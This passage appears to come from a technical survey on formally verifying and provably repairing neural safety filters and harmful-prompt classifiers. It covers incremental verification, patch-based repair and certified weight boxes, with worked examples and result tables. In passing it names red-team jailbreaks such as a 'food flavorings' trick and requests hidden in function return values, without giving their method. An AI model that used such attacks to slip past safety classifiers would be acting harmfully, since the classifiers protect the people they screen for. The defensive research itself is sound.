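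On a laptop, the loop took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and about 12 minutes for one with four, a cart balancing a pole. Shakhesi and colleagues don't give the size of the certified regions, but it can be calculated from the functions they publish. The certified region covers about 35% of the states that meet the safety limits in the first system. For the cart, it covers about 63% of the permitted combinations of the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart's certificate uses only those two variables, because the safety limits leave out the cart's position and speed. The 12-minute run is therefore weak evidence that the method can handle four dimensions, and Shakhesi and colleagues write that the verifier's running time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

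*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network as the certificate for problems with up to six dimensions. The certificates assume a fixed backup controller instead of the best possible one. The verifier must prove that every certified state is within the safety limits and that the backup controller leads from it to another certified state.

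The existing way to train such a certificate uses an attack to look for violations. The attack starts from a state and moves step by step towards a worse one, so it finds isolated points near where it starts. Clement and colleagues instead label random states by whether they violate the conditions, and train a set of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes. Their method draws training examples from the boxes where violations are concentrated, and checks each example exactly before using it. Once it stops finding violations, it calls the verifier.

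The table gives their averages over three runs. A state is workable if the backup controller stays within the limits for 100 simulated steps. The certified region is the share of workable states that the certificate includes.

| System | State variables | Region with attacks | Region with boxes | Time with attacks | Time with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
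| Wheeled robot | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none in time | 61.6% | timed out | 29 min |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

The boxes made the region much larger for the robot arm but changed it little for the pendulum, the wheeled robot and the cart. Clement and colleagues attribute the cart's result to its curved boundary, which boxes fit badly. The times with attacks are rough estimates, since the standard deviation for the robot arm was 172 minutes, more than the average.

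They also tried drawing training examples at random from the whole state space. This took 1,934 rounds for the pendulum, compared with 1,563 using the boxes. For the robot arm, it had produced no verified certificate after 5,000 rounds, while using the boxes took 2,129.

These proofs apply to a neural network that imitates the system's motion, and they hold for the real system only where the network matches that system exactly. In five simulated races with obstacles, the model car crashed every time without the filter and never with it. However, the backup controller, which is the subject of the proof, crashed in four of the five races when it drove alone. The simulation included disturbances and a steering delay, while the verified model assumed, among other things, a corridor of constant width. The filter also braked when it predicted a state outside the certified region, a precaution the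 proof doesn't cover. The five races without a crash are therefore not a test of the proof alone, and they are compatible with a crash rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

### When nobody finds a violation

A complete verifier lets these loops end in a proof, because if it finds no violation, none exists in X. If a red team finds none, the result covers only the inputs it tried. Jha and Seshia similarly distinguish two questions a learner can ask. The first is whether the filter is correct, which is answered with either yes or a counterexample. The second is whether anyone has a counterexample, and a "no" may only mean that the search missed it.

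Automated attacks can also miss violations because, as Clement and colleagues point out, an attack explores only a small neighbourhood, and unsafe states may remain elsewhere. In the attack-based training of the robot arm, the verifier had to run nine times on average before it certified the result.

A red team doesn't sample prompts at random, so an operator can't apply the rule of three when the team finds no failures. Replacing the team with a verifier requires a property φ that a program can evaluate, but no program can determine with certainty whether a text is harmful. Kezins and Ekka's boxes avoid this problem, but a proof about a box doesn't cover harmful prompts whose vectors fall outside it.

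A loop that relies on a red team alone can still prove, for example, that a type of classifier cannot work. Suppose a cook asks an innocent question and receives exactly the same answer as an attacker who uses the "food flavorings" trick. A classifier that reads only the answer must treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong whatever its weights are. These two examples are enough to show that the classifier has to read the question as well.

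A red team can also prove that a filter is right by eliminating every alternative. In the example with 1,000 thresholds, a harmful prompt that scores 400 and a harmless one that scores 399 leave only the threshold of 400. The proof assumes that one of the 1,000 candidates is right. Under the same assumption, the mistake bound also applies to red teams, so no team can find more than nine counterexamples against the halving learner. But if a team finds six and then no more, the operator can't tell whether the current threshold is right or the team has missed a counterexample.

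For other sets of candidates, elimination takes far more examples. Suppose the candidates are 999 rules that each block a different phrase, plus a rule that blocks nothing, and none of the phrases is harmful. A verifier could confirm the last rule in a single call. A red team would have to show that each of the 999 phrases is harmless, because the rule blocking any phrase it skipped would remain a candidate. In learning theory, the teaching dimension of a set is the number of examples an ideal teacher would need to identify the hardest target in it. Jha and Seshia cite a proof that it can be as high as the number of candidates minus one, as it is here.

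Elimination doesn't work for a neural network. No finite list of prompts can single out one version, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the verdict on every listed prompt the same. The operator can rerun the list on each new version to show that it still blocks every attack found so far. That result doesn't extend to unlisted prompts without a verifier or some other argument about how the classifier behaves on them.

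## Can the old proof be reused for the updated model?

A verifier's proof applies to one set of weights, so the operator has to run the verifier again after an update. Verifying a single property can take many minutes, even for a small network. Since many updates change the weights only slightly, researchers have looked for ways to start the new proof from the old one.

### Proof by cases

Most complete verifiers for neural networks use a method called branch and bound. It works best on networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and in each state its output is a linear function of its input.

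As a small example, suppose a classifier computes three features of an input, x, y and z, each between −1 and 1, and gives it the score

s = [ReLU(x) − x] + [ReLU(y) − y] + 0.4·[ReLU(z) − z] + 0.55.

The classifier blocks an input if s is at least 0, and the operator wants to prove that it blocks every combination of the three features. It does, because none of the brackets can be negative, but nobody could see this by inspection in a larger network.

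The verifier first computes a lower bound on the score by taking the worst value of each term separately. ReLU(x) can be 0 and −x can be −1, so the bound on the first bracket is −1, even though no single x produces both values. The total is −1 − 1 − 0.4 + 0.55 = −1.85. This bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may be higher.

The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0. In the first case ReLU(x) equals x, so the bracket is 0. In the second the bracket is −x, which is positive. The bound rises to −0.85 in both cases, which is still too low. Splitting each case on y gives four cases with a bound of 0.15 each, which completes the proof without a split on z. The record of the splits is a tree with seven nodes: the original problem, two intermediate cases and four final ones, called leaves.

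A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Branch and bound is sound because each bound is at or below the true minimum, and the leaves together cover the whole region. A verifier is complete if it also proves every true property and returns a counterexample for every false one. Branch and bound is complete because once it has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is linear and linear programming gives the exact minimum, so the search must end. However, k neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, so the method is practical only when it settles most cases before fixing every neuron.

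### Starting from the leaves

Suppose an update lowers the weight on ReLU(x) from 1 to 0.9. When x is positive, the first bracket is now −0.1x, which can be as low as −0.1. A new proof would take the same seven checks, and the first three would fail again.

IVAN, the tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), avoids those three checks by starting from the leaves of the old tree and computing new bounds only there. In the example, the two leaves with x ≥ 0 now have a bound of 0.05 and the other two still have 0.15, so four checks complete the proof.

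If the update also lowers the weight on ReLU(y) to 0.9, the bound for the leaf where x and y are both positive falls to −0.05. The verifier splits that leaf on z, which gives two cases with a bound of 0.35, and doesn't split the other three leaves. This takes six checks, while a fresh proof would take nine.

Reusing the old proof's tree is sound because its leaves cover the whole region whatever the weights are, and the verifier recomputes the bound at each leaf. A badly chosen tree slows verification but can't make a false property pass.

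Starting from the leaves avoids at most just under half of the checks, because a tree with n leaves has n − 1 other nodes. IVAN avoids more by removing splits that helped little. Suppose the original verifier had split on z first. The bound would have risen only from −1.85 to −1.45, and the verifier would still have had to split on x and y in both halves, giving 15 nodes and eight leaves. IVAN measures how far each split raised the bounds, removes the split on z, and keeps the subtree from one half, which is the four-leaf tree from before. A fresh proof in the old order would take 15 checks, starting from the old leaves would take eight, and starting from the pruned tree's leaves would take four.

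Some updates are so small that no check is necessary. Every leaf in the original example had a margin of 0.15, and ReLU(x) is never more than 1, so lowering its weight by up to 0.15 can't make any bound negative. Ugare and colleagues prove a general version for updates that change only the last layer. The old tree remains a proof if the size of the weight change is at most

m / (‖C‖ · η),

where m is the lowest bound in the old proof, C is the vector that defines the property, and η is the greatest length of any vector that can enter the last layer.

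### Small updates and large ones

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks that recognise handwritten digits or everyday objects. They checked whether a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Most of the updates rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits, which reduces the computing resources needed to run a network. Other updates changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than starting a new proof, so values below 1 mean it was slower.

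| Network | Neurons | 16 bits | 8 bits | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Objects, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

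The gains were largest on hard problems. In the best case, IVAN cut a tree of 345 nodes to one with 14 leaves, and the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2. On easy problems it was slightly slower than a fresh proof because storing and processing the tree takes time. On 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it was 9.5 times faster for 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times faster for 8-bit rounding.

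Unlike rounding weights, retraining on a red team's findings is meant to change how the network behaves on some inputs, so these experiments don't show how much time IVAN would save after such retraining. The results with random weight changes suggest that the saving depends on how far the weights move.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called Olive, which changes the order of the checks. It starts with the leaves that look most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how deep they are in the old tree and how low their old bounds were. Olive can often stop early if the property is now false, but if the property is true, every leaf still needs a check and Olive takes about as long as IVAN. Across 15 altered networks, the average speedup over a fresh proof ranged from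 1.7 to 36 times for Olive's balanced version and from 1.6 to 3.6 times for IVAN.

They also pruned the networks by setting some of the weights to zero. On two object-recognition networks, both tools were roughly two to three times faster than a fresh proof with up to 3% of the weights pruned. At 7%, both were between 8 and 14 times slower, and at 12% they were at least 30 times slower. On two digit networks, however, both tools still saved time at 12%, so the percentage at which reuse stops saving time depends on the network. An operator who can't tell in advance which will be faster could run the reused and fresh proofs side by side and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice the computation of running the faster one alone.

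### Old contradictions and moving regions

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) reuses a different part of the proof. Its solver, DeepInc, writes the network as a set of equations, adds the condition that the property fails, and looks for an input that satisfies both. A case closes when one of the equations can't hold. In the example with x, y and z, a failure requires the score s to be negative, but the equation for s gives at least 0.15 in each of the four final cases.

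DeepInc stores the assumptions of each closed case and the location of the equation that closed it. After an update, it rebuilds that equation with the new weights and recomputes the bounds on its variables. With a weight of 0.9 on ReLU(x), the equation gives at least 0.05, so the contradiction still holds. If the old run found a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in the same case and in nearby ones. This would help an operator check whether a repair has worked. Yang and colleagues report that DeepInc was usually faster when the modification was not large, sometimes by several orders of magnitude if the property held both before and after the modification. When it was slower, they found signs that a small change in the weights had substantially changed the network's behaviour.

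In some applications the inputs to be verified also change. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives the example of an object detector that processes video. Nobody can verify the detector in advance for every possible frame, but a verifier could check the region around the current frame before the rest of the system uses the detector's output. If a check fails, the system has to stop until somebody repairs the network.

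Wei and Liu speed up re-verification by reusing the old division of inputs into cases, a method they call branch management. In their illustration, a network's output must stay between −2 and 12 for every input from −5 to 3. A single calculation bounds the output between 0 and 13, which is inconclusive. Splitting the inputs at −1 gives bounds of 2 to 10 on the left and 0 to 5 on the right, so the property holds. If the input range then shifts to −4.5 to 3.5, the left part shrinks to −4.5 to −1, so the old result still covers it. The right part now extends to 3.5, so the verifier has to check it again, but it can keep the split at −1.

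Wei and Liu look for a margin within which the weights can change without invalidating the old result. One way is to replace each weight with an interval and verify all the networks in that range at once. If only the later layers change, the verifier can also reuse its calculations for the earlier ones. Wei and Liu report speed-ups of up to 100 times.

The method relies on each region being close to the last one, as it usually is in a video. Attackers have no reason to change their attacks gradually, so when they switch from ordinary requests to ones hidden in function return values, the verifier may have nothing useful to start from.

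More recent methods reuse results between different questions about the same network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) stores the leaves from one question as a starting point for the next, an idea from IVAN. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has ruled out. These combinations remain impossible if the next question concerns a smaller set of inputs and a smaller set of forbidden outputs. Reusing them made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

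For a classifier, the forbidden outputs are the scores below the blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold shrinks that set, so the stored combinations stay valid. They are not guaranteed to stay valid if the threshold is raised or a new region of inputs is added. Elsaleh and colleagues' proof of validity also assumes that the weights stay the same, so it doesn't cover retraining.

### When the old property is false

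Suppose the update in the example had lowered the weight on ReLU(x) from 1 to 0.4. With x = 1 and both other features at 0, the score is 0.4 − 1 + 0.55 = −0.05, so the classifier now admits an input it used to block. The verifier can start from the old tree, but it will find a counterexample. Unless an update stays within a proven margin, the guarantee for the new network has to come from new checks, and reusing the old proof only makes them faster.

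An operator may also want to prove something that was never true of the old version. If version 1 lets through requests hidden in function return values, no proof can exist that it blocks them. The operator could reuse the tree from a neighbouring region as a guess at which splits will help, because the leaves of a tree cover any region the verifier applies it to. But the verifier has to compute every bound for the first time.

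Sometimes the old proof's branch-and-bound tree can't be reused at all. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines incremental verification as reuse between networks with the same architecture and similar parameters. The architecture matters because the splits in a tree refer to particular neurons. An operator who moves to a new base model, as Anthropic did between versions of its classifier, generally has no way to match the old neurons to the new ones.

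A different approach is to prove that the old and new networks behave alike. *Revisiting Differential Verification* studies this for networks that engineers prune or retrain after validating them, and investigates which kinds of equivalence a verifier can prove efficiently. If both versions give the same verdict on every input in a region, every guarantee about verdicts in that region carries over. An update made after a red-team finding is supposed to change the verdict on the new attack, so the operator would have to exclude the attack inputs from the equivalence proof and verify them separately.

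### Text is not an image

Incremental verifiers have so far worked on networks much smaller than language-model classifiers. The 512-neuron digit network has about 270,000 weights. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model Kezins and Ekka used for their toxicity classifiers, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 30,000 times as many. It also contains attention layers and smooth activation functions, which don't have distinct on and off states. Verifiers can approximately bound the output of such layers, but according to Kezins and Ekka, the errors accumulate with depth until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

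Even with more computing power, the region would be hard to choose. For an image, the usual region allows each pixel to change slightly, and a picture of a 7 remains a picture of a 7. Words can't be adjusted slightly in the same way. A request for how to stop two chemicals from reacting uses nearly the same words as a request for how to make them react. Two requests for the same dangerous recipe may also share hardly any words.

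An operator could instead list acceptable substitutions for each word. If a prompt has 20 words and each has five possible versions, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Even a proof for all of them wouldn't cover the same request hidden in function return values.

Kezins and Ekka avoid the problem by drawing their boxes around vectors instead of texts. They adapted the idea from ANTONIO, a 2023 framework by Casadio and colleagues that draws boxes around the vectors of reworded sentences. To test whether the boxes capture harm in general, Kezins and Ekka drew them around 9,900 harmful prompts and checked them against 100 others. The box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the new prompts, but Llama's contained only 23%. Using several smaller boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. A proof for Llama's box would therefore not have covered most new harmful prompts, even those of the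 same general kind.

No box passed, partly because some of the harmful prompts inside the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the blocking thresholds. A box can pass only if the classifier already catches every prompt used to draw it.

Kezins and Ekka also tried a weaker guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would block. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but their test results imply that its false-block rate rose from 6% to 59%. The blocked shares describe the fitted distributions, so they apply to real prompts only if the fit is good.

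Reusing the old proof would help little here, because the check is already quick and most of the work after retraining is redrawing the boxes. The check also covers only the final step, not how the rest of the model turns a prompt into a vector.

Old trees could be more useful if an operator froze the language model and retrained only a small ReLU network that reads its vectors. The boxes would then stay in place, and the network could be small enough for IVAN and Olive to handle. However, their developers tested these tools only on images and aircraft advice.

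## Can an update be confined so that old behaviour provably stays?

An operator who lacks the resources to verify every new version can limit in advance what an update can change. One way is to alter the classifier's output only near the flaw, so that verdicts elsewhere stay the same. Another is to work out how far each weight can move before an old requirement might fail, and to keep every later update within those limits.

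### Editing one layer

Correcting a known mistake by editing weights is difficult because each weight in a ReLU network does two jobs. It helps to determine both where a neuron switches on and how fast its output grows after that. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a small network whose output for inputs x between 0 and 2 is

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

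The second neuron switches on at x = 1. Doubling its weight on x gives ReLU(2x − 1), which grows twice as fast but also switches on earlier, at x = 0.5. A solver searching for better weights must therefore allow for neurons switching on and off during the search, which is infeasible for all but very small networks.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by making two copies of the network. The switching copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy uses this pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes only the value copy's weights. Since the repair can't change the pattern for any input, the output depends linearly on the changes to any one layer.

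Suppose that N must give between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it now gives −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it now gives −1. Let a be the change to the first neuron's weight on x, and let b and c be the changes to the second neuron's weight and constant. The new outputs are:

- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5a
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

Finding the smallest changes that bring both outputs within their limits is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The answer is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0. If no change to the chosen layer could work, the software proves it.

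The same method can repair infinitely many inputs at once. The switching points don't move, so the new network is linear wherever the old one was. As in the repair loops for linear models, only the corners of each linear piece matter, so the operator only needs to include those in the linear program. Finding the corners is practical only along lines or planes through the input space, because the number of linear pieces grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

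The repair keeps the change in the weights small, but it doesn't confine the change in behaviour. In the example, the output changes at every x above 0, although the operator wanted to correct only two inputs. At x = 0.9 it falls from −0.9 to −1.44. At x = 1 the new function jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47, because the second neuron's output now starts at 1.13 instead of 0 when it switches on. An operator can protect the old verdicts on particular inputs by adding them to the linear program as constraints, but this protects only those inputs.

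The side effects were moderate in experiments by Sotoudeh and Thakur, who repaired an image-recognition network on 752 misleading photographs. The network had originally classified only 18.6% of them correctly. Editing the best of ten layers corrected all of them but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, from 93.6%. For two of the layers, the software proved that no repair existed.

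The repairs also helped on similar inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a handwritten-digit network along 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it. Accuracy on 10,000 other foggy images rose from 19.5% to 62.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 2.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning at one learning rate reached 79.5% on foggy images and lost 3.2 points on clean ones, but at another rate it lost 31.4 points on clean ones. On a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, repairing ten two-dimensional slices of the input space also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 violations elsewhere and broke none of 5,466 correct answers. These results were measured on samples, so they don't prove that the old behaviour stays.

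### A patch that fades out

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that limits where the network's behaviour changes. It leaves the original network as it is and adds a small patch network to its output. The patch acts on the linear region containing the faulty input, which is the set of inputs that activate the same neurons as the faulty one, and fades to zero just outside this region.

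The fading comes from a support function. Suppose that n inequalities aᵢx ≤ bᵢ define the region. For each of them, zᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢx is positive or zero if x satisfies the inequality and negative if it doesn't. REASSURE turns each zᵢ into a ramp,

g(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz),

which is 1 for z ≥ 0, 0 for z ≤ −1/γ, and a straight line in between. The support function combines the ramps:

S(x) = ReLU(g(z₁) + … + g(zₙ) − n + 1).

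Every ramp is 1 inside the region, so S(x) = 1 there, and S(x) falls to 0 once any ramp reaches 0. The number γ sets how sharply the patch fades.

The correction is a linear function p(x). A linear program chooses it so that the region meets the requirement and the largest correction within the region is as small as possible. The patch network then adds

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·S(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·S(x) − K),

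where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets in either direction. When S(x) = 1, this equals p(x). When S(x) = 0, both terms are zero and the patch adds nothing.

As an example, take a classifier that reads one feature x between 0 and 1 and blocks a prompt if its score is at least 0. Prompts are harmful from x = 0.4 upwards. The score is −0.3 up to x = 0.4, then rises in a straight line to 0.1 at x = 0.5 and in another to 1 at x = 1. The classifier therefore admits harmful prompts between 0.4 and 0.475. The faulty linear region runs from 0.4 to 0.5, and adding 0.3 throughout is enough to correct it. With γ = 100, the patch fades out over a distance of 1/100:

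| x | Old score | S(x) | Added | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | −0.300 | 0 | 0 | −0.300 |
| 0.395 | −0.300 | 0.5 | 0.150 | −0.150 |
| 0.400 | −0.300 | 1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.450 | −0.100 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.505 | 0.109 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| 0.520 | 0.136 | 0 | 0 | 0.136 |

The new version blocks every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. Below 0.39 and above 0.51, the scores are exactly what they were.

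Fu and Li prove that this works in general if γ is large enough. Linear regions that don't touch the patched one keep their old outputs exactly. A neighbouring region that met the requirement before still meets it, even where the patch is fading. Roughly, the output there moves in straight lines between the corrected values and the old ones, and since both are acceptable, so is everything between them. A patch for a new region therefore can't undo an earlier one.

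Separate patches for adjoining regions would both act on the shared border. If one region needs 0.3 added and its neighbour 0.2, adding both patches would raise the border by 0.5. REASSURE instead adds 0.3 to the two regions together and then subtracts 0.1 from the neighbour.

The theorem about neighbours covers only the requirement under repair, which in the example is that the classifier blocks harmful prompts. Suppose the operator wants a safety margin and asks for a score of at least 0.1. The patch then adds 0.4, and the classifier starts to block harmless prompts between 0.3975 and 0.4. Raising γ to 1,000 makes this strip ten times narrower, but no continuous function can eliminate it. The patch also treats the whole patched region as harmful, so any harmless prompts inside it would be blocked. Fu and Li prove only that a large enough γ exists, and leave how large it has to be to future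 work.

### What the patches changed

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with the single-layer repair of Sotoudeh and Thakur on three networks. Both methods corrected every fault they were given, but they had different effects on overall accuracy:

| Network | Faults corrected | Accuracy before | After REASSURE | After single-layer repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 images | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
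| Aircraft advice | 87 regions | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% |
| Photographs | 50 images | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the single-layer method, because its side effects depend on which layer is edited. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried all ten layers of their photograph network and reported the best, while Fu and Li edited only the last layer of theirs. For the aircraft network, Fu and Li tried two layers and also checked 79 linear regions that had been correct. REASSURE broke none of them, while the single-layer method broke up to 8% when it edited the first hidden layer and up to 66% when it edited the last.

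The faulty images in the digit experiment came from the same test set used to measure accuracy, so repairing them raises the measured accuracy by itself. Correcting 100 of the 10,000 test images adds one percentage point if nothing else changes, and accuracy rose by one point. After 10, 20 and 50 repairs, it rose by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points. To within rounding, the patches corrected their target images and had no net effect on the rest.

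A red team's finding is usually one example of a family of attacks, and a patch confined to one linear region may miss most of that family. If requests hidden in function return values are spread over hundreds of regions, patching the region around one example doesn't fix those in other regions. REASSURE provably corrects undiscovered faults in the same region, but a region can be tiny in a network with many neurons.

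Starting the patch at a later layer might help. Fu and Li did this for the photographs, partly because describing a region of the original input space would have required too many inequalities. The patch then acts on images with similar activations at that layer, even if their pixels differ. Since these can include images the network used to classify correctly, the exact guarantee about distant inputs no longer holds for the images themselves, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points after 50 repairs.

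Each of these patches also added about 500,000 parameters on average. At that rate, 50 patches would add 25 million parameters to a network of 60 million. Each patch to the aircraft network, which had about 3,000 parameters, added only 66.

If an operator patched a small ReLU network that takes a frozen language model's vectors as input, the patch would affect only prompts whose vectors are close to the attack's. Some of those prompts could be harmless and worded quite differently from the attack.

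### A box of safe weights

Someone has to design each patch after finding the fault. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a limit that an operator can compute before knowing the next update. The limit is a locally invariant domain, a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one and in which every setting meets an old requirement, such as an error rate of at most 10% on the kind of prompts the classifier already handles.

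In their implementation, the set is a box, which gives each weight a minimum and a maximum. The operator can train on new findings with any method. After each step, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. The updated classifier is therefore in the box, so it still meets the requirement and needs no new check.

The update cannot push the error on the old prompts above 10%, whatever the new training data contain, even if an attacker planted misleading examples among the red team's findings. However, the box may contain no version that blocks the new attack. REASSURE, by contrast, always corrects the fault it is given but doesn't bound an error rate.

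To check a box of classifiers, the verifier needs the worst score that any of them could give each example. This calculation is the reverse of Kezins and Ekka's, because the vector is fixed and the weights vary.

Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and blocks a prompt at 0.5 or above. A harmful prompt with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 scores 0.8. If each weight can move by up to 0.3, the score can fall by at most 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.21, to 0.59, so every classifier with weights in this range blocks the prompt. If each weight can move by up to 0.5, the score can fall to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the verifier counts the prompt as an error.

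Once the verifier has repeated this for all the examples, its error count is an upper bound for every classifier in the box. The count can be too high because two prompts may fail at different corners of the box without any single classifier failing on both. In a network with several layers, the verifier passes the range of possible values from each layer to the next. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say this takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

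### Finding a useful box

A box that contains only the current weights is always safe if the classifier meets the requirement, but it allows no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for the largest box they can certify. With a limit of 10%, the search works with the quantity

size of box + λ · (10% − error bound for box),

where λ is a penalty that is never negative. The search alternates between two steps. It changes the box to increase this quantity, then raises λ if the error bound exceeds 10% or lowers it if there is room to spare. While the box breaks the limit, the growing penalty pushes it to shrink.

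An error count changes in jumps, which gives the search no direction to follow. The program therefore searches with a smooth substitute, the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The search can end on a box that slightly breaks the limit, so the final check uses the actual error count.

A larger box is not always more useful. In one run, the boxes kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the ones that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search enlarges boxes by widening the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while keeping the important weights nearly fixed. They save boxes during the search so that later training can use whichever suits it best.

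The search also works better with a preview of the next task. In a test with handwritten digits, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. With a few examples of that task, the program could identify the weights it would need and freeze most of the others, which raised accuracy to 73%, though this varied a lot between runs. The best result without a preview was 39%. An operator responding to a red team already has the new attacks, which could serve as the preview.

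InterContiNet, which Wolczyk and colleagues introduced in 2022, had already confined weights to a box. It starts with a large box and shrinks it until the network is accurate enough. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, its boxes tend to collapse to almost nothing, and it does not correct for the limited number of examples. They also found their own search faster. On two digit tasks, finding the box took 13 seconds with their method and 52 with InterContiNet. Training took 43 seconds in total with their method, 70 with InterContiNet, and 16 without a box.

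### The sampling correction

The count covers only the examples that the verifier checked, while the operator wants a limit for all prompts of that kind. If the examples are independent draws from the old distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary allowance:

highest permitted count = limit − √(ln(1/β) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and β is the accepted risk of a wrong certificate. For 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is √(3.00/4,000), or about 2.7%. To certify an error of at most 10%, the bound measured on the sample must therefore be at most about 7.3%, or 145 errors in 2,000. An exact binomial test, which is less cautious, would permit about 177.

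One such test covers all of the infinitely many classifiers in the box. For each prompt in the sample, the verifier records whether any classifier in the box might get it wrong. The sample then gives an estimate of the share of such prompts in the whole distribution, and no classifier in the box can have an error rate higher than that share. The operator can even train the update on the same 2,000 examples, because the certificate already covers every classifier in the box.

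The box, however, must not depend on the evaluation examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe these examples as held out from training, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset for training and then to search for the box, and it never checks the finished box on fresh data. Because the search can adjust two limits for every weight, it could find a box that does well on those examples only by chance. The count is still correct for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality then no longer supports the 95% confidence for new prompts.

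If the operator can get more data, they can fix this by drawing 2,000 new examples after the search has ended and computing the bound on them once. If the result is above 7.3%, the operator needs a smaller box and another fresh sample.

Keeping several boxes requires a further correction, because one might pass by luck. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saved a box every 20 steps in 700-step searches, which gives 35 boxes. To be 95% confident in all 35 at once, an operator could divide β by 35, which would lower the highest permitted count from 7.3% to about 6.0%.

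### Less room after every update

An operator who fixes a second finding will want to protect that fix too. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a new box around the updated weights for the new requirement and keep only its overlap with the old box. Any classifier whose weights lie in the overlap meets both requirements. This is simpler than combining safety filters for a car, where the overlap of two controlled invariant sets may leave the car without a safe action.

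The drawback is that the room for further updates can shrink but never grow. Suppose the first box allows one weight to lie between 1.0 and 2.0. The operator trains it to 1.8 and finds that the new requirement holds between 1.6 and 2.3, which leaves 1.6 to 2.0. A third update moves the weight to 1.65, and the next requirement holds between 1.2 and 1.7. The weight must now stay between 1.6 and 1.7, a tenth of the original width.

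The overlap always contains the current weights, so the operator never loses the version in use. But in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' digit experiments, which added five tasks one after another, average accuracy in the harder settings declined as tasks were added. The methods without guarantees that they tested also lost accuracy.

An operator who keeps old data can recover some room for updates by computing a single box around the current weights for all the requirements together. This box may extend well beyond the overlap of the separate boxes, but the operator needs to certify it on old examples that the search hasn't used. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that using a single box drastically improved their results on digits.

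The guarantee keeps the error below the chosen limit, which may be much looser than the classifier's current performance. If version 1 misses 2% of the old harmful prompts and the limit is 10%, an update inside the box could miss up to five times as many. It could also let through particular prompts that version 1 blocked. To limit such changes, an operator could certify a different requirement, such as agreement with version 1 on 99% of prompts, though the box would probably be smaller.

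### A test on hate speech

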